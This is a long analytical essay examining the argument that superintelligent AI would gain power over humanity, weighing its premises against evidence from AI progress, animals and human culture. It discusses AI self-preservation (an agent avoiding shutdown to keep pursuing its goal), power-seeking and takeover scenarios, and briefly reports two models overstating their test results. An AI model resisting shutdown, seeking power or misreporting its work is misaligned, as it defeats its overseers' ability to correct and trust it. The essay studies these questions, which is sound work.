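# Would advanced AI gain power because it is intelligent? The evidence for and against

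## The argument in three steps

One of the most common arguments for catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) has three steps: machines will surpass human intelligence, greater intelligence brings power, and most goals end badly for people if a powerful machine pursues them hard enough. The bad outcomes include human extinction and disempowerment, meaning humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, whether or not anyone dies.

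People who have studied the argument closely still disagree about how far to trust it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for philosophers, describe a small but vocal group who expect extinction by default, others who think catastrophe unlikely but worth guarding against, and sceptics who doubt that the risk reaches even that level. Part of the trouble is that the three steps leave a good deal unsaid. For the conclusion to follow, the argument needs five premises:

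1. People will build superintelligence, meaning AI far above the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
2. At least some of these systems will be agents with goals of their own.
3. Their greater intelligence will give these agents more power over the future than people have.
4. Most goals, if an agent with that much power pursues them hard enough, end badly for people.
5. The goals these agents actually have will conflict with what people want, badly enough to fall among the goals that end badly.

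Conclusion: unless people take special measures, building superintelligence will probably end in catastrophe.

The short version of the argument leaves out the premises about agents and conflict. If advanced AI systems are not agents, the danger the argument describes may not arise. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks why a very intelligent system could not play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do those things, or wanting anything at all. Such a system might be dangerous if people misused it, but it would have no goal of its own to pursue too hard.

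The premise about conflict is just as easy to overlook. It is a claim about most goals, so a developer who managed to give a system one of the exceptions would have a powerful superintelligence and no catastrophe. The argument therefore also needs a reason to think that developers will fail to do this.

### The basic terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) uses "goal-directed" to mean much the same thing: a system that systematically picks actions which make some states of the world more likely than others. This definition is deliberately broad enough to include people, who on the whole still bring about certain outcomes even though their preferences are often inconsistent.

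An agent pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals as means to something else. Hardly anyone values a completed tax return for its own sake, but most people file one to avoid trouble that would interfere with what they do care about. The example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which centers on two theses that others in the debate have since used.

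One step is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. However intelligent an AI was, it could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and a mind can be very good at these while wanting something that seems mad to everyone else. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. His preference may be irrational, but it wouldn't stop him from planning flawlessly around it.

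Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to become less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build.

The other thesis is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same means. Bostrom's candidates for these means include survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, and acquiring technology and resources. Even without a fear of death, the sand-counter would have reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then finish counting.

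Power, or influence, is the ability to change how likely different outcomes in the world are. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give nearly the same definition: the ability to modify one's environment. Some other definitions would settle the question too easily. Gallow notes that if "power" just means being able to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then any agent would benefit from having it, but that gives no reason to think that an AI's gain must be humanity's loss.

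A system is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its developers or users want. This category is broad enough to include a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, as the philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

### How the argument grew

The oldest versions of the argument contain almost nothing about goals. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", so that at some stage people should expect them to take control. Turing goes straight from thinking to control without mentioning what the machines might want.

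In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) gave a reason to think that machines would not stop at the human level. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that already contains the premise about conflict.

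The argument began to focus on goals in 2008, when the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to have certain "basic drives" unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom credits Omohundro with the pioneering work on instrumental convergence, but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull like those people feel. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom combined the two theses with the claim that the first superintelligence might gain a large enough lead to dominate the world. He argued that an agent with strange goals and no limit on the resources it sought could easily wipe out humanity, because people are made of useful atoms and depend on local resources to survive. As Gallow observes, Bostrom hedged most of these claims and never set them out as a careful argument with numbered premises.

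Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) called this worry the gorilla problem. Gorillas now live at the mercy of a more intelligent species, and people might end up in the same position relative to their machines. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) called it the "second species" argument and split it into four premises: (1) people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; (2) those AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals; (3) the goals will by default be misaligned; and (4) the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. Ngo, who defended the argument, was most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, then the third. He was least confident in the second, which the short version of the argument leaves out.

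Some versions of the argument make no claim about AI's goals. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists the second-species argument separately, in a version that goes straight from the premise that humans dominate other animals to the conclusion that AI would dominate humans.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) argues from six premises, including some about why anyone would build such a system. The premises are that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; that there will be strong incentives to do so; that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people; that the problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered; and that this will be a catastrophe. The extra premises about incentives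 and deployment matter because a misaligned system poses little threat if nobody wants to use it.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has reconstructed the argument twice. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022) begins with the claim that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed. Grace, Young and Hart (2024) claim only that at least some such systems are likely to be. The newer premise is much easier to defend, but it makes the later steps harder to defend, because a handful of badly motivated agents would have to prevail in a world that may also contain a great many harmless systems. The 2024 version also states an assumption that others often leave implicit, that nobody makes any special effort to reduce the risk. Grace, Young and Hart think people may well make such efforts, but leave them out because they want the argument to help decide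 whether the efforts are worth making.

The most recent and bluntest statement of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They contend that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare). They consider loss of control easy to predict, whereas Carlsmith writes in his abstract that agents would "plausibly" have incentives to seek power.

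### Who disputes which premise

Few critics reject all three steps. A review in the newsletter Understanding AI, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025), summarizes Yudkowsky and Soares's case as three claims: superhuman AI is coming, it will gain great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to ensure it uses that power well. The reviewer thinks people who dismiss the first claim are too complacent, and agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that developers cannot reliably design a model to follow human values. The reviewer thinks only the claim about power is badly wrong.

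The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, objects to the same step, though he grants that an AI could have the skills and drives of a successful politician. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that power has to follow. They also doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful idea, because they think people working with AI will keep pace with AI in most tasks that matter.

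The philosophers tend to criticize a different part of the argument. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence will exist, that it will have desires, and even that those desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and then asks whether anything alarming follows.

| Critic | Premise in dispute | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grace | Agents, conflict and power | Useful AI may pursue goals only weakly, near-miss goals may be tolerable, and human power comes largely from society |
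| Patel | Power | Power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get people to cooperate |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Power | People can keep highly capable systems from acquiring dangerous power |
| Understanding AI | Power | Real-world experiments are slow, and a rogue AI would start with few resources |
| Thorstad | Most goals end badly; conflict | Leading arguments do not show that AI would seek power to a catastrophic degree |
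| Gallow | Most goals end badly | Random desires give an agent no general bias towards survival or resources |

Grace's position is easy to misread from a table. The 2022 essay lists gaps in the argument, and Grace allows that someone may be able to fill a given gap, or may already have filled it.

### What each premise must deliver

A premise can be true but too weak to support the next one. Bales and colleagues note that the argument needs systems that are highly capable at tasks useful for gaining power, and they suggest "supercapability" as a better word than "superintelligence". The systems don't need to be conscious, and the argument doesn't depend on a single quantity called general intelligence. It also matters whom the AI is compared with. Grace argues that an AI agent's real rival is a person equipped with the best AI tools of the day, so a system could beat every unaided human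 and still have no great lead.

The argument also has to use "intelligence" in the same sense in every premise. If the word means success at reaching goals across many environments, power follows almost by definition. Someone's question led Patel to see that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. The link to power needs separate support if "intelligence" instead means skill at reasoning and solving problems.

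The argument requires agents whose goals reach far enough ahead for power to be worth gaining, and who look for new ways to achieve those goals. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game, to use Grace's example, has no reason to spend the time gathering resources for better chess in future. Grace contrasts the expected utility maximiser, an idealised agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value, with a machine that tidies a house by following a vast number of if-then rules. The machine reliably produces tidy houses, but it has no tendency to look for new ways of doing so, let alone to seize power.

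The argument also requires AI to gain so much power that people cannot take control back. Wealth and influence alone would not be enough. Grace, Young and Hart describe two ways this could happen. An AI might destroy humanity quickly, using technology or strategy beyond human reach, or a population of AIs might accumulate resources over time until people no longer mattered much. Intelligence need not be the only cause. Bales and colleagues add that software is cheap to copy, so capable AIs could become very numerous, and that people might hand power over, as a military might by giving AI control of its drones. Refuting the step from intelligence to power therefore would not by itself show that AI will remain weak.

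The premise about most goals needs the most support, and Thorstad divides it into stages. The first claim is that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal. The second is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue power, which does not follow from the first. Thorstad could use more money for all sorts of purposes but would not rob a bank, even if he were sure of getting away with it, because other things matter to him as well. The argument requires a still stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which defends the pessimistic view, also accepts that ordinary instrumental convergence is too weak, and that the argument needs a wide variety of ends to imply strategies that would kill everyone, given the opportunity.

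Finally, the conflict between an AI's goals and human ones has to be large. The green-tea enthusiast is misaligned, but no one would expect it to end civilisation. Thorstad suggests that misalignment would be serious enough if an agent saw far too little wrong with disempowering people, or if it valued some other goal so highly that success there outweighed the harm in its view. Grace points out that people already differ in what they value, and that leaving the long-run future to an AI whose values fell within that human range might be no worse, on average, than leaving it to a stranger. The argument for catastrophe therefore has to show either that the AI's goals would fall well outside that range, or that even a small difference becomes disastrous once something very powerful acts on it.

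## Will machines surpass human intelligence?

Whether machines will surpass human intelligence depends on which humans they are compared with. An AI might outperform a typical person, the best person in a particular field, or organised humanity with its institutions, accumulated knowledge and tools. The argument defines superintelligence as outperforming the best individuals in nearly every field, which an AI could do while remaining far less capable than organised humanity.

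### Individuals and organised humanity

Grace illustrates the difference with two imaginary people. Alice is a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average 21st-century American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob has far more control over his surroundings because he lives among people who share and accumulate discoveries and coordinate on a large scale.

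The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. Grace concludes that an AI somewhat smarter than any one person should not be able to outdo such a project on its own.

That conclusion applies to one AI or a few. A very large number of copies might match organised humanity even if each was only as good as the best human expert. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing what humanity already knows and at coordinating.

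Organised humanity also keeps getting more capable, because its tools now include AI. Grace gives the example of an AI agent that makes art, which would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015 but hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use an image generator. An agent may keep some advantages over a person with tools. Developers might be unable to build an equally good tool without accidentally creating an agent, and an agent can take the final goal into account at every stage. It also loses no time passing work between person and tool. Grace expects this last advantage to matter mostly for quick, minor tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone can use a calculator for a large financial decision.

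The later steps of the argument require AI to outmatch organised humanity, including any AI tools still working for people. But an AI slightly better than the best experts could do enormous harm without that ability if some highly destructive idea lies only slightly beyond what people have thought of so far.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), the best AI models of early 2023 had more general knowledge than any living person, but did little better than guessing on science questions that required careful reasoning. Two years later, the best models outscored PhD-level experts on those questions.

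AI is now better than the best people at solving open problems in mathematics. In mid-2025, AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In December 2026, djbinder counted in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open math problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. For 42% of the problems, there is a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did much more than find exceptions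 to other people's conjectures. However, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model failed on roughly nine out of ten.

In the most striking of the October results, OpenAI's model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The function's nontrivial zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis says that they all have real part 1/2. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens said he had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". Another respondent, Roman Sauer, found that a geometric construction from his own work appeared in the solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as could be.

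Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full Riemann hypothesis, working with internal Claude models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Alpöge's proof came from a person using an AI tool, the combination that Grace thinks an AI agent would have to beat. But well before October, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* credited AI systems with significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics, including on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

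None of this has yet had much effect outside mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, but was confident that some of the ideas would be useful once mathematicians understood them.

AI does less well at paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This is very rapid progress, but the AI still falls short of the human professionals on more than half the projects, and those professionals are not necessarily the best in their fields.

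Results in AI research, which matter most for what happens next, are mixed. In October 2026 Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

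Google DeepMind reported in the same month that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress in AI. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was saying in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His remark is weaker evidence than the lab's measurements, though the situation may have changed since they were made.

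The gap between mathematics and ordinary work may exist because current models are poor at learning as they go. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, though he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

### The intelligence explosion

A simple equation shows when Good's chain of machines designing better machines would speed up and when it would not:

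dI/dt = c·I^r

Here, I is the intelligence of the best AI systems, t is time, and dI/dt is how fast I is rising. The constant c covers everything else that affects the pace, such as the supply of computer chips. The exponent r measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into further progress. It is higher if smarter systems are much better at AI research, and lower if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

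Dividing both sides by I gives the proportional growth rate, c·I^(r−1). When r is less than 1, intelligence keeps growing, but this rate falls. When r is exactly 1, the rate stays at c and intelligence grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. The rate rises with intelligence only when r is greater than 1.

Under the equation, each doubling of I takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

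| r | Second doubling | First five doublings | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 11.2 years | Each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 12 months | 5 years | Each doubling takes a year |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 2.8 years | I becomes infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.9 years | I becomes infinite after 2 years |

If r is 2, the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six and the next three, so infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Intelligence can't actually become infinite, so at some point r would have to fall or a physical limit would stop the growth. The important question is how intelligent AI would become before then. There is also no agreed unit for I, so r is hard to measure. A model that answers twice as many test questions as its predecessor is not obviously twice as intelligent.

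AI could overtake people without an intelligence explosion, because even with r below 1, intelligence in this equation eventually passes any fixed level. Companies can also raise c by buying more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Counting the improvements that developers make after initial training, they estimate that the best models advance as if computing power were growing more than 30-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They conclude that AI could drive a century of technological progress in under a decade, although they expect much smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

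An intelligence explosion would matter most for the comparison between AI and organised humanity. If AI improves gradually and companies sell each new model, people's tools improve along with it. But if one company's systems improve greatly within months, they could pull far ahead of the tools everyone else has.

Researchers disagree about how likely that is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) put the question to Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil traced most of their disagreement to the "software-only singularity", the idea that, with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, better AI systems would use those resources so much more efficiently for AI research that each advance would speed up the next for a long time before the effect faded.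 This might produce something like ten years of progress in six months. In terms of the equation, r would have to stay above 1 while c stayed constant.

Erdil thought the evidence was too thin to give this more than a 10–20% chance in the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He thought AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expected the remaining weaknesses of AI systems, such as their need for huge amounts of data, to fade quickly once progress accelerated. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Both thought their probabilities were not very far apart, and that either one was high enough to justify a serious plan.

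Epoch AI's test and Google DeepMind's October figures support Erdil's caution, since both suggest that AI was still some way from doing the research by itself. They provide less evidence for or against Kokotajlo's view of what would happen once it could.

Other people's views span a similar range. In Patel's 2026 interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's case, has come to doubt that people worried about AI safety should focus on the explosion at all (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

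Past forecasts give some guidance about whom to trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

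Forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a major unsolved math problem in about 2054. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics with known answers, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

Todd's scoring is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in cognitive ability. It is a weaker reason to expect an explosion, because 18 months of faster-than-expected progress is compatible with r above or below 1. Most forecasters were right about economic effects, which bear on power. They expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd finds none. The philosopher Dan Williams suggests separating claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go (*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally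 Correct*, 2026). The evidence that AI will surpass the best individuals at most cognitive tasks is now strong, but estimates of when still range from next year to the 2040s.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

So far "intelligence" has mostly meant cognitive ability, or skill at reasoning, learning and solving problems. The word can also mean goal-achieving ability. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the best-known definition of this kind. As Häggström (2021) quotes it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter also express the idea as a formula:

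Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything observed so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a simulated world, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, with the total reward in each one capped.
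- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Reward stands for success at whatever the goal there happens to be.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Simple environments count for more: one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
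- Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence, the weighted total of its success across all the environments.

No one can calculate an exact score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. More important for the argument, the formula measures only success, so an agent that thinks brilliantly but achieves nothing scores badly.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for AI catastrophe depends on switching between two senses of "intelligence". They reduce the case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. In their view, "intelligence" here means general intelligence, a full set of cognitive abilities at or above the human level. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, and here they take the word to mean instrumental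 intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. But general intelligence includes the ability to think about ethics and about whether one's goals are good. An AI that could do this better than people would presumably notice that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong.

Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Those who fear catastrophe readily imagine it realising that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that its reflections would stop there, before it realises that killing people is bad.

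Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is the only kind the argument needs. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would judge the alternatives by that same goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would nearly always be its current one. Häggström allows for some odd exceptions. For example, if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find, but promised to maintain a mountain-sized heap of them if the maximiser changed its goal, the maximiser would agree.

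On the Go player, Häggström points out that being able to consider a thought doesn't mean being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", as it does by the Go player's standard, then the claim that killing people is bad, other things being equal, is false. The AI could fully understand that people mean something else by the word and still not care.

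This reply fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold but cannot rule it out, and he admits that his defence is somewhat circular because it assumes that stable final goals, such as making paperclips, are possible. Even if the conditions did hold, people might not be safe. If the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might have moral reasons to replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

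Häggström has the stronger argument on the narrow question, because the ability to reason about ethics does not guarantee the motive to act on that reasoning.

 

But if, as he says, the argument needs only instrumental intelligence, then the claim that machines will surpass people must also be about instrumental intelligence. Proofs in mathematics do little to support that claim.

If "intelligence" always means the ability to achieve goals, then the step from intelligence to power is nearly true by definition. It is only nearly true because the formula adds up results from many environments, so an AI could score well overall and still do badly in a world where it starts with no money, allies or legal rights. The harder task is then to show that machines will surpass people in this sense. That requires showing that AI can achieve its goals in the real world even when organised humanity opposes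 it, which is most of what the step from intelligence to power was supposed to prove.

If intelligence means cognitive ability, the claim that machines will surpass people is well supported, and they already have at solving open problems in mathematics. But the claim that intelligence leads to power needs separate evidence, because proving the Riemann hypothesis would take extraordinary skill at reasoning and wouldn't give the prover control over anyone.

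The Remote Labor Index falls somewhere between the two meanings. Finishing a freelance project achieves a goal in the world, but the client chose the goal and supplied the brief, and nobody was trying to stop the AI.

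## Has intelligence brought power to animals, people and companies?

Animals, people and organisations differ in cognitive ability, so comparing them is a rough way to check whether that ability brings power. None of them is much like an AI, but the best-known argument that intelligence brings power is based on comparing people with other animals.

### The second-species argument

When people and other animals want the same piece of land, people nearly always get it. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* attributes this to people's greater cognitive ability and argues that if AI surpasses people in cognitive ability, people will lose control of the future to it. Bostrom argues that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to switch humanity off, but people could see threats coming and plan around them. He expects a superintelligent agent to be better at this than people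 are.

Carlsmith often uses the argument when he has time for only two sentences on AI risk, but he calls it "very far from airtight logic". One difficulty is that it generalises from a single case, since only one species dominates the planet. Humans differ from chimpanzees in language, group size and the length of childhood learning, as well as in raw problem-solving ability. We can't tell from the comparison alone which of these differences mattered.

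Grace doesn't find the same pattern elsewhere in nature. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats, but they don't rule gnats or obviously have more control over their surroundings. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because elephants and gnats hardly ever want the same thing, and the second-species argument is about species that do. Ravens may be a better example. They do about as well as great apes on tests of physical and social cognition, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, and neither ravens nor apes have anything close to human power. Cognitive ability at that level evidently doesn't bring much power, though higher levels might still bring a great deal.

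*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) judges species mainly by how long they last. *Homo sapiens* is young by that standard, and the paper concludes that evolution provides too little evidence for confident claims about the value of general intelligence. That seems right about survival, but survival is a poor measure of power. A beetle species could last a hundred million years and have little effect on anything outside the log it lives in. The paper also warns that rapid cultural change lets people develop technologies that could destroy them, and only a species that is already very powerful can have that problem.

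### Culture as the rival explanation

The main alternative to the second-species argument is that people became powerful by sharing and accumulating discoveries. This is why Grace's Bob, an average modern American, can do so much more than Alice, the Stone Age genius. Unaided human intelligence, Grace writes, achieves "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2016) makes a similar point with an imaginary survival contest between a troop of capuchin monkeys and a team of work colleagues in a remote African forest. Neither side has any equipment, and the side with more survivors after a year wins. The monkeys would probably win despite their much smaller brains, unless someone had taught the colleagues which plants are poisonous and how to make fire without matches.

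The writer David Chapman argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, that technologies that made a big difference began to accumulate only in the past few thousand, and that the enormous gains since the Industrial Revolution almost certainly didn't come from any rise in innate intelligence. Early humans were more powerful than this suggests, since they used fire and had reached Australia long before anyone farmed. Still, people's power has grown far more than their brains have changed. Human-level intelligence is therefore not enough for great power, though it may be necessary, because chimpanzees have had just as long and have accumulated very little technology.

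Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested two possible explanations for why humans could accumulate so much when chimpanzees could not. If people have more general intelligence than apes, young children should beat apes at all kinds of tasks by about the same margin. If people instead evolved special skills for learning from one another, children should be well ahead on social tasks at an age when they are still no better than apes at physical ones.

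The researchers gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year and would not start school for years. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests over several days. The physical tasks included keeping track of hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, working out what a person was trying to do, and solving a problem after watching someone else solve it. The table gives the share of correct responses.

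| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Physical: using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Social: copying a solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, and the children got about twice as many of the social tasks right. Without the copying task, the children's lead on the social tasks would shrink from 38 percentage points to about 20, which is still large.

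People designed and ran the tests, which might have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues doubt that this explains much, since the apes were bolder than the children around new people and objects, and earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no sign that it mattered whether the apes interacted with a human or another ape. They take more seriously the possibility that the special human skill is understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, because the children also did better on three physical tasks that required them to work out a cause before acting.

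The study provides less evidence about adults, who reason about the physical world far better than any chimpanzee. Herrmann and colleagues attribute that advantage to children's early social skills, which let them learn what their group already knows. But human brains also keep developing for years after age two and a half, and the experiment couldn't separate the two explanations without children who had grown up outside any culture.

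Learning from other people is a cognitive ability, so the cultural explanation still partly depends on intelligence. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* argues that intelligence gives people control of the world by letting them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* likewise attributes human dominance to superior "cognitive and coordination abilities". Including coordination makes the premise about animals more plausible, but the analogy then applies only to an AI that is better than people at both coordinating and thinking.

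### Why numbers matter

If culture is the source of human power, then a large group should be able to do more than a small one whose members are just as clever. Henrich published a simple model of this in 2004. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most end up worse than the person they copied, but now and then a lucky guess or a useful mistake makes someone better. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. In one version of the model, learners copy their parents some of the time:

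Δz = p · [β(ε + ln N) − α]

- Δz is the change in average skill from one generation to the next.
- p is how often learners copy the most skilled person and not a parent.
- α is the skill that a typical learner loses by copying imperfectly.
- β measures how much learners' results vary.
- N is the number of people who share information with one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
- ε is a constant, about 0.577.

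Suppose α is 7 and β and p are both 1. In a group of 300 people, Δz is about −0.7, so each generation is less skilled than the last. In a group of 3,000, Δz is about +1.6, so skill keeps growing even if nobody in the group is cleverer than the people in the smaller one. The break-even point is about 616 people.

Ability matters in this model too. If people were better at copying, so that α fell from 7 to 6, the break-even point would drop to about 227. Cleverer learners can make progress in smaller groups, and a large enough group can make up for weak learners.

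Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, tested the prediction on the fishing gear of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact. They counted each society's tools and the parts in each tool. A stick for prying clams off a reef had one part, while a crab trap with a baited lever had 16. The islands with small populations had fewer and simpler tools.

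Ten societies is a small sample, and an earlier study of 20 hunter-gatherer groups had found no such effect. Their toolkits seemed to depend on how likely their food supply was to fail. Some of the same researchers then studied 40 farming and herding societies from around the world. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports that population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the total number of parts. Rainfall and temperature, which the researchers used to measure the risk to food supplies, made no significant difference.

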